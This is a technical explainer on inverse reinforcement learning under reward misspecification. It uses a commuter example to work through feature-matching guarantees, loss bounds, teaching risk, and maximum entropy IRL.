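# Inverse reinforcement learning when the true reward lies outside the feature span

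## What does it mean for a reward to lie outside the feature span?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants by searching for a reward function that would explain its recorded behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives every situation a numerical score. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that scores well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications such as predicting taxi drivers' routes and flying a remote-controlled helicopter through advanced manoeuvres using a reward function fitted to an expert pilot's flying. IRL is useful because people can often demonstrate a task long before they can write down a score for it.

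Many IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from the situation, such as speed or distance to the kerb. A designer picks the features in advance, and the method looks for the weights that best explain the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. They remarked that although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, but they still assumed that one exists and is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption is still common. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call linear rewards standard, and both *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) start from the same form.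 These methods run into trouble when the true reward lies outside the feature span, meaning that the demonstrator, or "expert", cares about something that no choice of weights can express.

### A commuter as a Markov decision process

The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a commuter driving to her office, the state is the road segment she is on, plus anything else the modeller records, such as the weather. An action is a turn at the next junction, and the transition probabilities include the chance that a closed lane forces a detour. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the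 present state and action. The reward also depends only on these, so how she reached a segment doesn't affect the reward she gets there.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's occupancy measure η(s) is the expected discounted number of times the commuter visits state s when she follows that policy. Her expected return J, the total discounted reward she can expect, is then the sum over states of visits times reward: J = Σ η(s)R(s). Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this form is convenient because it splits the calculation into computing η, which does not involve the reward, and computing J from η, which is linear in the reward.

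Now let the reward be linear in features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights. The weights factor out of the sum, so the return is J = w·μ, where μ = Σ η(s)φ(s) gives the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. Suppose the features are minutes and dollars of toll, and the commuter can take either back roads, which take 20 minutes and are free, or a bridge, which takes 14 minutes and costs $4. If she takes the bridge three days in four, and discounting over so short a trip is negligible, her feature expectations are 15.5 minutes and $3. With a weight of −1 on each minute and each dollar, her average return is −18.5. For any other weights, a learner could compute her return from the same two feature expectations, without knowing anything else about her behaviour.

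With those weights the bridge is worth −18 and the back roads −20, so a perfectly rational commuter would never take the back roads. Real people do, and most IRL methods allow for this by modelling the expert as noisily rational. In the version that *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes as classic, the probability of a trajectory (here, a route) is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the modelled person favours higher reward. At β = 0 she picks routes at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best one. With a gap of 2 between the routes, she takes the bridge on 88% of trips if β = 1 and on 75% if β = 0.55. Because the weights and β enter only as a product, her choices alone cannot distinguish strong preferences with a low β from mild preferences with a high β. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability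 in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a related version, the Boltzmann-rational policy, which applies the exponential to each action in turn, using the action's long-run value.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that randomness in the model lets the learner treat suboptimal actions as mistakes. Without that randomness, the learner may find no informative reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves this for linear MDPs, where both the transitions and the reward are linear in the features. If, at every time step, no plane through feature space separates the actions the expert takes from those she avoids, the only linear reward under which she is optimal is zero everywhere. Every behaviour is optimal under that reward, so it doesn't explain why she behaves as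 she does.

### The span, and a test for leaving it

The feature span is the set of all reward functions that some weighting of the features produces. With two features and a thousand road segments, it is a two-dimensional plane in a thousand-dimensional space of possible rewards. A reward can lie outside the span when the features compress the state in this way. If each segment had its own feature, the span would include every possible reward, which is why *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) treats the assumption of known features as harmless in discrete environments and worth testing in continuous ones.

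When the true reward lies outside the feature span, even the closest weighted sum of features leaves a residual ε(s), so R(s) = w·φ(s) + ε(s). The simplest definition of "closest" is the weighted sum that minimizes the largest error over all states. Abbeel and Ng use this decomposition when they state that the shortfall of their feature-matching method grows at most in proportion to the largest residual.

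Two states are often enough to show that a residual must exist. Suppose two road segments each take five minutes and have no toll, but one runs past a school. The commuter dislikes driving around children, so her reward is −8 for that segment and −5 for the other. The segments have identical feature vectors, so any weights give them the same score. The best single score is −6.5, which is off by 1.5 for each. In general, if two states have the same features but different rewards (aliased states), the residual for at least one of them is at least half the difference between their rewards.

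But a reward can fail this test and do no harm. In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward of every state raises every policy's return by c/(1−γ) and does not change their ranking. The constant does matter when trips end, because a bonus of 2 per segment adds 16 to a trip of eight segments and only 10 to a trip of five, which favours trips with more segments. Reward shaping is a less obvious example of a harmless failure. Suppose the commuter feels some relief for every kilometre she gets closer to the office. Two five-minute segments then have different rewards if one takes her there more directly, so the aliased-states test finds a residual. But the total relief is the same for every route from her house to the office.

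Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state; for the commuter, Φ is minus the distance to the office. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, these terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving in the long run only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that shaping preserves the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero at terminal states, which rules out the per-segment bonus above. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. A reward class is therefore misspecified in a way that matters only if it contains no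 reward equivalent to the true one.

Comparing policies instead of states gives a test that is unaffected by these harmless differences. If two policies have the same feature expectations but different expected returns, neither the true reward nor any equivalent reward lies in the span. For example, the commuter might have two free 20-minute routes, worth −20 and −23 to her because the second passes the school. Every choice of weights gives the routes equal returns. Shaping shifts both true returns by the same amount and scaling cannot make them equal, so every equivalent of her reward still gives the routes different returns. The converse also holds. The occupancy measures of all policies in a finite MDP form a convex set, and the return is linear on that set, so if policies with equal feature expectations always have equal returns, the return must be w·μ plus a constant for some w. Applying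 this test requires knowing the true reward, but the learner sees only behaviour.

### Three ways to end up outside

The school is the clearest case because the expert responds to something that nobody recorded as a feature. The learner often lacks this information entirely, since the road database may not include schools. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this situation, where the demonstrator acted on observations that are not in the record. Its method assigns each recorded trajectory one hidden factor that stands in for whatever is missing, without trying to reconstruct the observations themselves.

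A learner may also have every relevant feature and still fail, because the true reward combines them in a way that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. For example, the commuter may mind neither expressways nor rain but hate being on an expressway in the rain.

| Expressway | Rain | True reward | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 | −1 |
| no | yes | 0 | −1 |
| yes | yes | −4 | −3 |

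No two rows have the same features, so the reward passes the aliased-states test, but it still lies outside the feature span. Any additive score gives the top and bottom rows the same total as the two middle rows, and here the totals are −4 and 0. The fit in the last column, with a constant of 1 and a weight of −2 on each feature, is off by 1 in every row, and every additive score is off by at least 1 in some row. The fit also penalizes dry expressways, which the commuter does not dislike. Much the same mismatch appears in an experiment in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, where the true reward contains products of different state variables and the learner has only the square of each variable.

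In the remaining case, the reward is not a function of the current state. Abbeel and Ng include "not changing lanes too often" among the things a driver trades off, and whether a lane change is one too many depends on how many came before it. Similarly, a commuter may accept one toll but resent a second. Her reward at the second toll plaza depends on whether she has already paid today, which a state that records only her position does not include. Giving every state its own feature would not help here. Skalse and Abate also point to examples from their earlier work of natural preferences that no reward function expresses, so adding variables to the state may not always be enough either.

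The boundaries between these cases depend on how the modeller defines the state. If the state includes the number of tolls already paid, the commuter's resentment becomes an ordinary function of the state. Some repairs are much harder than others. Accounting for schools requires data on where they are. Capturing an interaction between rain and expressways only requires multiplying two numbers the learner already has. Handling dependence on history requires a larger state, which makes the planning problem larger.

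### Copying the commuter and reusing her reward

How much it matters that the true reward lies outside the feature span depends on what the learned reward is for. One use is imitation, where the learner tries to behave as the expert does in the same environment. Skalse and Abate observe that the inferred preferences then need not be the expert's true ones, as long as they help to reproduce the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward, and that its guarantee depends on matching feature expectations.

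The other use is planning in a new environment, which is much of the reason for learning a reward. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy unusable while the reward still applies. Villin and colleagues formalize this goal. In each new environment, they measure how much less value the policy that is optimal for the learned reward achieves than the best possible policy, judging both by the expert's true reward. They want the largest such gap over a set of environments to be small. Their guarantees assume that the true reward is linear in known features.

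When the true reward lies outside the span, a learned reward can predict choices perfectly in the original setting and still produce bad plans in a new one. Suppose the school is on the commuter's back roads, so that they are worth −23 to her against −18 for the bridge, a gap of 5. The learner's only features are minutes and tolls. Weights of −1 per minute and −0.25 per dollar give the back roads −20 and the bridge −15, also a gap of 5, so at any given β they predict her choice probabilities exactly. Then she moves to a town with no school on either route, where the free road takes 20 minutes and the toll road takes 14 and costs $8. Her true values are −20 and −22, so she would prefer the free road. The learned weights give −20 and −16, so a planner that uses them would send her on the toll road.

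## What does matching the expert's feature counts guarantee, and how much can be lost?

If the commuter's reward lies in the feature span, a learner can copy her on her usual roads with a guarantee: any policy whose feature expectations are close to hers achieves nearly the same return as she does, measured by her own reward. Abbeel and Ng gave an algorithm for finding such a policy and a three-line proof of the guarantee. Only one line of the proof uses the assumption that her reward lies in the span.

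### The algorithm and its proof

The learner knows everything about the MDP except the reward. It has k features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a set of recorded trajectories. Averaging the discounted feature totals over the trajectories gives an estimate of μ_E, the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is w*·φ(s), and that the absolute values of the weights in w* add up to at most 1. The learner also has a planner that finds the best policy for any given reward. The algorithm runs as follows:

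1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance τ, stop.
4. Otherwise, use the planner to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the "inverse" part because it guesses a reward that would explain why the expert did not behave like any policy found so far. Step 4 finds the best policy under that reward. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds on the order of k/((1−γ)²τ²) · log(k/((1−γ)τ)). At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within τ of the expert's. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout.

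The commuter's case takes only two rounds. She takes the bridge three days in four, so her feature expectations are 15.5 minutes and $3. Suppose the learner's first policy is always to take the back roads, which take 20 minutes and have no tolls. Compared with that policy, she travels for 4.5 fewer minutes and pays $3 more, so the weights that best separate the two are about −0.83 per minute and +0.55 per dollar. These weights imply that she enjoys paying tolls, and the optimal policy under them is always to take the bridge. Her feature expectations lie exactly on the line between those of the two policies, so no weights favour her over both, and the loop stops. The mixture that takes the bridge with probability 3/4 matches her feature expectations exactly, although the only reward the learner inferred had the wrong sign on tolls.

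The proof compares the expert's policy π_E with the learner's policy π̃:

|J(π_E) − J(π̃)| = |w*·μ_E − w*·μ(π̃)|

≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ_E − μ(π̃)‖₂

≤ 1 · τ

The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third uses the limits on the weights and on the distance between the feature expectations. The first line requires the reward to lie in the span, because it replaces each return with a product of weights and feature expectations. Without that step, the closeness of μ_E and μ(π̃) wouldn't limit the difference in returns. The proof doesn't require the expert to be optimal, and Abbeel and Ng describe her as trying to maximize her reward "without necessarily succeeding". If she drives badly, the learner will drive about as badly. The proof doesn't require the learner to recover w* either, because the bound holds for every allowed w*.

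Neither of Abbeel and Ng's experiments tests a true reward known to lie outside the feature span. In the first, they divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 blocks, gave the learner one feature per block, and built the true reward as a weighted sum of those features. In the second, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The learned policies looked similar enough to the demonstrations, but Abbeel and Ng could not measure any loss of return because the demonstrations had no specified true reward.

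### A game with the same dependence

Feature matching ties the learner to the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* removes that limitation by treating the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy to maximize its reward relative to the expert's, while an opponent chooses the reward weights to minimize it. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad. With that knowledge, the learner can do better than the expert. In their driving simulator, one expert drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road, and had 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The older feature-matching algorithm reproduced both rates exactly. The game version drove at medium speed and had no collisions or off-road events.

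The guarantee for the game version also assumes that returns can be written as w*·μ, and when the true reward lies outside the feature span, the game version can fail in a way that plain matching avoids. Suppose the commuter takes a 21-minute route with a $1 toll because the free 20-minute route passes a school. By her own reward, her route is worth −22 and the school route −23. The learner's only features are time and tolls, and the school route is better on both, so it wins under any weights that penalize them. The game version would choose the school route, and its guarantee would imply an improvement, but she would be worse off by 1. A learner that matched her features would have stayed on her route.

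### The constant hidden in "graceful degradation"

Abbeel and Ng state that when the true reward differs from a linear combination of the features by a residual ε(s), their algorithm "still enjoys a graceful degradation of performance". The shortfall is O(‖ε‖∞), meaning at most an unspecified constant times the largest absolute residual in any state.

The constant is easy to derive. Split each return into the part that comes from the features and the part that comes from the residual:

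J(π_E) − J(π̃) = w*·(μ_E − μ(π̃)) + Σ (η_E(s) − η̃(s)) ε(s)

where η_E and η̃ are the two policies' occupancy measures. The first term is the one in the three-line proof, so it is at most τ. The second is at most ‖ε‖∞ multiplied by the L1 distance between the occupancy measures, which is the sum over states of the absolute difference in visits. Every occupancy measure adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so the L1 distance can't exceed 2/(1−γ). The loss is therefore at most

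τ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ).

Syed and Schapire's main theorem contains the same term. Their error bound includes 2/(1−γ) times the representation error, which they define as the largest residual left by the best weights.

The hidden constant is 2/(1−γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. It grows with the horizon because the learner can incur the residual at every step. But when rewards lie between −1 and 1, two policies' returns can also differ by at most 2/(1−γ), so a residual of 0.1 can lower the learner's return relative to the expert's by at most a tenth of that range. The worst-case loss therefore grows only in proportion to the residual. Whether it is acceptable depends on how small a residual the designer can guarantee, and a designer who has overlooked a feature can't guarantee that it is small.

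The intermediate form of the bound, which keeps the L1 distance, is often more informative. Suppose the two free 20-minute routes, worth −20 and −23 to the commuter, differ only in the pair of segments from earlier, one of them beside the school, and each segment has a residual of magnitude 1.5. If the commuter avoids the school and the learner drives past it, their visit counts differ by one on each segment, so the L1 distance is 2. The bound is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which is exactly what the learner loses.

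The bound with 2/(1−γ) is nearly tight too. In a three-state MDP, the agent starts in a state with reward 0 and chooses between two states it can never leave, one with reward +1 at every step and the other with −1. The learner's only feature equals 1 everywhere. The best-fitting weight is 0, so the largest residual is 1, and at γ = 0.9 the bound is 20. The expert goes to the good state and earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while a policy that goes to the bad state earns −9. Both have feature expectations of 10, so the learner can match the expert's feature expectations exactly and still earn 18 less.

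The loss is 2 less than the bound of 20 because both policies are in the start state at the first time step. When rewards depend only on the state, the first step never adds to the loss, so the bound improves to 2γ‖ε‖∞/(1−γ), which is exactly 18 here. When rewards also depend on the action, the factor of 2/(1−γ) cannot be improved. For example, with one state, two actions worth +1 and −1, and the same constant feature, the loss is the full 20.

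In the three-state example, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would stop at its first check and return whatever policy it started with, because no weight on a constant feature separates the expert from any other policy. Yet the demonstrations show which state the expert enters, and a learner that copied her action in the start state would lose no reward. The algorithm discards this information when it reduces her trajectories to feature expectations.

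### Computing the worst case exactly

The bounds above allow for any residual of a given size and any pair of policies. For a particular MDP and a particular true reward, a linear program gives the exact worst case. Linear programming minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. Here the unknowns are x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The program minimizes the true return Σ x(s,a)R(s) subject to three sets of constraints:

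- Every x(s,a) is at least 0.
- For every state, Σₐ x(s,a) equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected arrivals from all state–action pairs.
- For every feature i, Σ x(s,a)φᵢ(s) equals the expert's feature expectation for i.

The second set, the Bellman flow constraints, keeps the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that every x satisfying the first two sets is the occupancy measure of an actual policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/Σₐ x(s,a). They also show that every mixture of policies can be replaced by a single policy with the same occupancy measure, so the program covers the mixtures that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns. The third set restricts the search to policies whose feature counts match the expert's. Subtracting the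 program's minimum from the expert's return gives the most that perfect feature matching can lose.

In a small version of the problem, the commuter has three routes: the bridge (14 minutes, $4, worth −18), a back road (20 minutes, free, −20) and a second back road past the school (20 minutes, free, −23). She takes the bridge on three days in four and the first back road otherwise, for an average of −18.5. Any policy that matches her averages of 15.5 minutes and $3 must also take the bridge three days in four, but it can split the remaining days between the back roads in any proportion. In the worst case it always takes the school road on those days, which gives an average of −19.25 and a loss of 0.75. If no trip has more than four segments, the crude bound is 1.5 × 8 = 12. The actual loss is much smaller because matching the features rules out most of the ways a policy could differ from hers.

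Harmless residuals, such as the commuter's relief at getting closer to the office, also don't affect the loss that the program finds, even though they make the crude bound positive.

The linear program requires the true reward, so the learner can't use it, but a designer can use it to audit a feature set against rewards she considers plausible. If she knows only that no residual exceeds some size δ, the worst-case loss is δ times the largest L1 distance between the expert's occupancy measure and that of any matching policy. Finding this distance is not a linear program. The direct method solves one linear program for every way of assigning plus or minus signs to the states, which is feasible for ten states but not for a thousand.

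Syed and colleagues used the flow constraints to solve the learning problem itself in one pass, up to a hundred times faster than the iterative game. The two methods share the same guarantee but can return different policies, as their driving experiments show. The researchers had both methods learn from an expert who cared only about speed, then scored the results on randomly drawn true weights. The one-pass method earned 8.84 on average and the iterative one 9.83, against 8.25 for the expert. All of those rewards were inside the feature span. When the true reward lies outside it, the choice among policies that the learner rates equally can account for the whole loss.

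### Teaching risk

In the residual bound, the missing part of the reward can be an arbitrary function. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study a more structured case in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. The true reward is linear in k features φ(s), with a weight vector w* of length 1, and the expert (whom they call the teacher) knows all the features. The learner observes only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A deletes some of the features. The learner cannot observe directions in the kernel of A, which are the directions in feature space that A maps to zero.

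They define the teaching risk ρ as the largest value of w*·v over vectors v of length at most 1 in the kernel. This equals the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel. It is 0 when the learner can observe everything the reward depends on, and 1 when the learner can observe none of it. If the commuter's weights are −1 per minute, −1 per dollar and −3 for passing a school, scaled to length 1, and the learner has no school feature, then ρ = 3/√11 ≈ 0.90. The earlier residual is the dot product of the hidden part of w* with φ(s), so it is never larger than ρ times the length of φ(s).

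Suppose that the learner matches the expert's feature expectations, as far as it can observe them, to within τ. Haug and colleagues' Theorem 1 then puts the gap in true return below

τ/σ + ρ · diameter.

Here σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector perpendicular to its kernel, and the diameter is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into an observable part and a hidden part. The observable part has length at most τ/σ, and the hidden part is no longer than the diameter. Under w*, the hidden part changes the return by at most ρ times its length.

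Their example is a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The learner has a single feature, which marks the centre cell. The centre's reward is 0, so the whole of w* is hidden and ρ = 1. The optimal policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, and its mirror image does the same on the left. Both pass through the centre equally often, so the learner cannot distinguish them. With the rewards as listed and γ = 0.9, the optimal policy earns about 6.2 and its mirror image about −6.2, the worst return any policy can get.

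The expert can reduce the danger by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. If she goes to the centre and then alternates between it and the cell to its right, she earns only about 2.1. But no policy visits the centre more often, so a learner that matches her feature counts must also keep returning there. The worst it can do is step left each time and earn about −2.1. An optimal demonstration is therefore not always the safest one for a learner that lacks features, but the expert can use this only if she knows which features the learner lacks.

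Haug and colleagues then measured how much learners lose. They used a 20 by 20 grid divided into 100 blocks, with one true feature per block and randomly drawn reward weights. For each number of dimensions from 1 to 100, they drew five random worldviews and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on demonstrations from an optimal policy. As ρ fell, performance varied less from run to run. But learners often did well even when ρ was fairly large, and the paper calls its bound "overly conservative". A high ρ also hurt learners less when γ was larger. Their explanation is that a patient agent only needs to know where some good state is, even a distant one, while an impatient agent must recognize the good states nearby.

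The bound is conservative largely because it uses the diameter, which measures how far apart policies can be in every direction, including the observable directions, where the learner has already matched the expert. With the commuter's three routes, the largest distance is between the bridge and the school route: 6 minutes, 4 dollars and one school, or √53 ≈ 7.3. In her own units the hidden weight is 3, so the bound is about 22. Policies can differ by at most 1 in the hidden direction, which is the number of times they pass the school. The proof uses the diameter only to limit the hidden part, so the diameter can be replaced with 1, which lowers the bound to 3. A commuter who always takes the first back road could lose exactly 3.

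The experiments are also a mild test. A random worldview blends all 100 features, so almost every visible dimension carries a little information about every block. If a designer forgets schools, by contrast, a feature that may matter a great deal is missing entirely. And the algorithm did not search for the worst policy that matches the expert's feature counts. The results are good evidence about typical losses in grids of this kind, but weak evidence about how large the loss from an unlucky omission can be.

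### Does an optimal expert look suboptimal to the learner?

Haug and colleagues also claim, in their Proposition 1, that whenever ρ is above 0, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. This must exclude a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies tie. The claim would be very useful if it held generally. A learner watching an optimal expert could then discover that a feature was missing, because no weights would make her behaviour optimal.

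The proof assumes that the set of all policies' feature expectations has a smooth boundary, like that of a ball or an egg. At each point on such a boundary, exactly one direction points straight outwards, and the optimal policy's feature expectations for w* lie where that direction is w*. The learner's rewards can only point in directions it can observe, so if w* has a hidden component, none of them points in the direction of w*.

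But Haug and colleagues define their MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and the assumption fails for such MDPs whenever there are at least two features. Finitely many linear flow constraints define the occupancy measures, so the feature expectations form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. At a corner, many weight vectors have the same optimal policy.

Finding weights under which the expert is optimal does not show that the learner's features are complete. Suppose the expert is a commuter with three routes: an expressway that takes 14 minutes, and a back road and a school road that each take 20. Her reward is −1 per minute and −3 for passing the school, so the routes are worth −14, −20 and −23. The learner's only feature is minutes, so ρ = 3/√10, or about 0.95, and nearly all of w* is hidden. Yet with a weight of −1 per minute, the expressway is the unique best route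 under both the learner's reward and hers. Her choice therefore looks optimal and gives the learner no sign that passing the school matters to her.

Their Theorem 2 still holds, because its proof doesn't use the smooth boundary. It guarantees that, under some reward the learner can represent, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal by at most diameter × ‖A‖ × ρ/√(1−ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. So if the teaching risk ρ is small, an optimal expert looks nearly optimal. For large ρ the bound is loose. In the three-route example it allows an apparent shortfall of about 18, although no two routes differ by more than 6 minutes and the actual shortfall is 0.

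### Recent work on "misspecified" imitation

In recent work on imitation learning, theorists usually use "misspecification" to mean something other than a true reward outside the feature span. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour with any policy in their policy class (the set of policies available to them), such as a robot whose body differs from that of the person it is copying. The researchers still assume that the true reward belongs to the learner's reward class.

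Their algorithm alternates between finding a reward in the reward class that separates the expert from the learner and improving the policy under that reward. To save computation, it starts the policy search from states that the expert, or some other useful policy, has visited. When expert data is unlimited and searches start from the expert's states, they bound the loss by the sum of three terms. The first reflects the limits of the policy class and grows in proportion to the number of steps H, the second reflects imperfect policy optimization, and the third shrinks with more rounds of reward updates. They note that the third term goes to zero because of "reward realizability", the assumption that the true reward is in the reward class.

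Without that assumption, the earlier argument has a fourth term. If the nearest reward in the class is off by at most δ at every step, each policy's return under it is off by at most Hδ, so the gap between expert and learner can be larger by up to 2Hδ. More rounds of training or a richer policy class will not reduce this term. Their experiments don't test it, since they create the mismatch by blocking the expert's path through a maze, limiting the learner's time, or changing the lengths and joint ranges of a simulated robot's limbs.

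The same paper contains a method that avoids the problem by comparing the learner's whole occupancy measure with the expert's, using test functions that need not come from any reward class. Its guarantee holds for every bounded reward, including those the features cannot express. But the method must compare every pair of policies in the class and requires the transition probabilities. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues regard it as infeasible for policy classes such as neural networks.

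Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *ROIL* that algorithms as different as Syed and colleagues' linear program and generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a neural network to tell expert from learner, assume that the true reward lies in the class they search. Their own method considers only policies that take the expert's action wherever the data include one, and picks the one with the smallest worst-case loss over rewards in the span. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the demonstrations cover every state, the expert's policy is the only one left, so the learner loses nothing, whatever the true reward is.

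With partial coverage, the method of Doko and colleagues has to rely on the features again, and their guarantee for that case applies only to rewards in the span. They also give an example with the same layout as the one with two absorbing states, except that the single feature is the reward itself. If the data omit the start state, there are no actions to copy there, and their method splits its choice evenly between the good state and the bad one, losing 9 at γ = 0.9. They note that feature matching, which fails when features are missing, may do well in this example because the expert's frequent visits to the good state show which way she went.

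*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) learns the expert's long-run action values without first learning a reward. It leaves open for future work which notions of misspecification are appropriate for its algorithm, and whether its approximation guarantee needs to hold only for the states and actions that the expert visits.

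## What does maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning converge to when no weights are right?

Usually, more than one distribution over trajectories matches the expert's feature expectations. In the three-route problem, the learner can divide the days when it doesn't take the bridge in any proportion between the two back roads. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the matching distribution with the most entropy, meaning the most random one. Here that splits those days evenly, because the two back roads have identical features. The learner then passes the school one day in eight and loses 0.375 per trip, half the worst-case loss of 0.75.

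The rule also gives every trajectory a probability, so the learner can predict behaviour as well as copy it. Ziebart and colleagues developed it on noisy records of real driving and used it to infer drivers' destinations and routes from partial trips.

### Deriving the model

The derivation is shortest when transitions are deterministic, so that the commuter's actions fix her trajectory τ. Let φ(τ) be the total of each feature along τ. The learner wants the distribution P that maximizes the entropy H(P) = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), subject to two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and Σ P(τ)φ(τ) = μ_E. Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, a vector w for the features and a number λ for the total, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

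−ln P(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w), the partition function, is the sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over all trajectories. This is the noisily rational commuter from earlier, with β absorbed into the weights. The difference is that nobody had to assume she chooses this way. The exponential form follows from the constraints, and the weights that look like a reward are the multipliers on the features. Recent work still starts from this model, for example *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

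To find w, the learner maximizes the average log-probability of the recorded trajectories, which is w·μ_E − ln Z(w). The derivative of ln Z(w) is the model's own feature expectations μ(w), so the gradient is

μ_E − μ(w)

or expert minus model. If the commuter pays more in tolls than the model does, the toll weight goes up. The second derivative is minus the covariance of the feature totals under the model, so the objective has no false peaks. At the maximum the gradient is zero and the model's feature expectations equal the expert's.

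None of these steps uses the commuter's true reward, so the match is exact even if no weights reproduce her behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues claim "the same performance guarantees as existing methods" for their approach, but those guarantees cover only rewards in the feature span.

### Coffee and parking

Suppose the commuter has four routes of equal length and cost. Feature a marks the routes with a coffee shop, and feature b marks the routes with somewhere to park. She likes to stop for coffee, which requires both a shop and parking, so the route with both has a reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and the others have a reward of 0. At β = 1 she takes the route with both nine times as often as each of the others. The learner's features include a and b but not their product.

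| Coffee shop (a) | Parking (b) | True reward | Commuter | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | ln 9 | 27/36 | 25/36 |
| yes | no | 0 | 3/36 | 5/36 |
| no | yes | 0 | 3/36 | 5/36 |
| no | no | 0 | 3/36 | 1/36 |

Each feature is present on 30/36, or 5/6, of her trips, and the fitted model matches both frequencies. The model makes each route's probability proportional to the exponential of a sum of weights, so the two features are independent when all four combinations are available. It therefore takes the route with both features on 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36 of trips. The odds of having each feature are 5 to 1, so each weight is ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

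The model predicts that she takes the route with only a coffee shop five times as often as the route with neither, but she is indifferent between them because a coffee shop without parking is worth nothing to her. The learner gives coffee shops a positive weight as a proxy for the combination of a coffee shop and parking, which it cannot represent.

Many other experts would produce the same weights. Someone who took the route with both features on five trips in six, and the route with neither on the sixth, would also encounter each feature on 5/6 of trips. The learner would again give each feature a weight of ln 5, although this person never takes a route with only one feature.

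### Two projections that meet

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/Q(τ)), measures how far the fitted model Q is from the commuter's trajectory distribution P. It measures, in nats, how much worse Q predicts trajectories drawn from P than P itself does. It is zero only if P and Q are the same, and infinite if P gives positive probability to a trajectory that has zero probability under Q.

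The fitted model solves two different minimization problems. First, among all distributions that match μ_E, exponential or not, it is the closest to uniform. It is therefore also the one with the most entropy, since KL(P‖uniform) = ln N − H(P) for N trajectories. Second, among the exponential family, meaning the distributions P_w for all possible weights, it minimizes KL(E‖P_w), where E is the expert's distribution. This is the same as maximizing the likelihood, because the expert's entropy does not depend on w. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) treats the first problem as the information projection and the second as the moment projection. Only one distribution both matches μ_E and has the exponential form, so the two problems have the same solution, and Arora and Doshi describe matching features with maximum entropy as equivalent to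 maximum likelihood.

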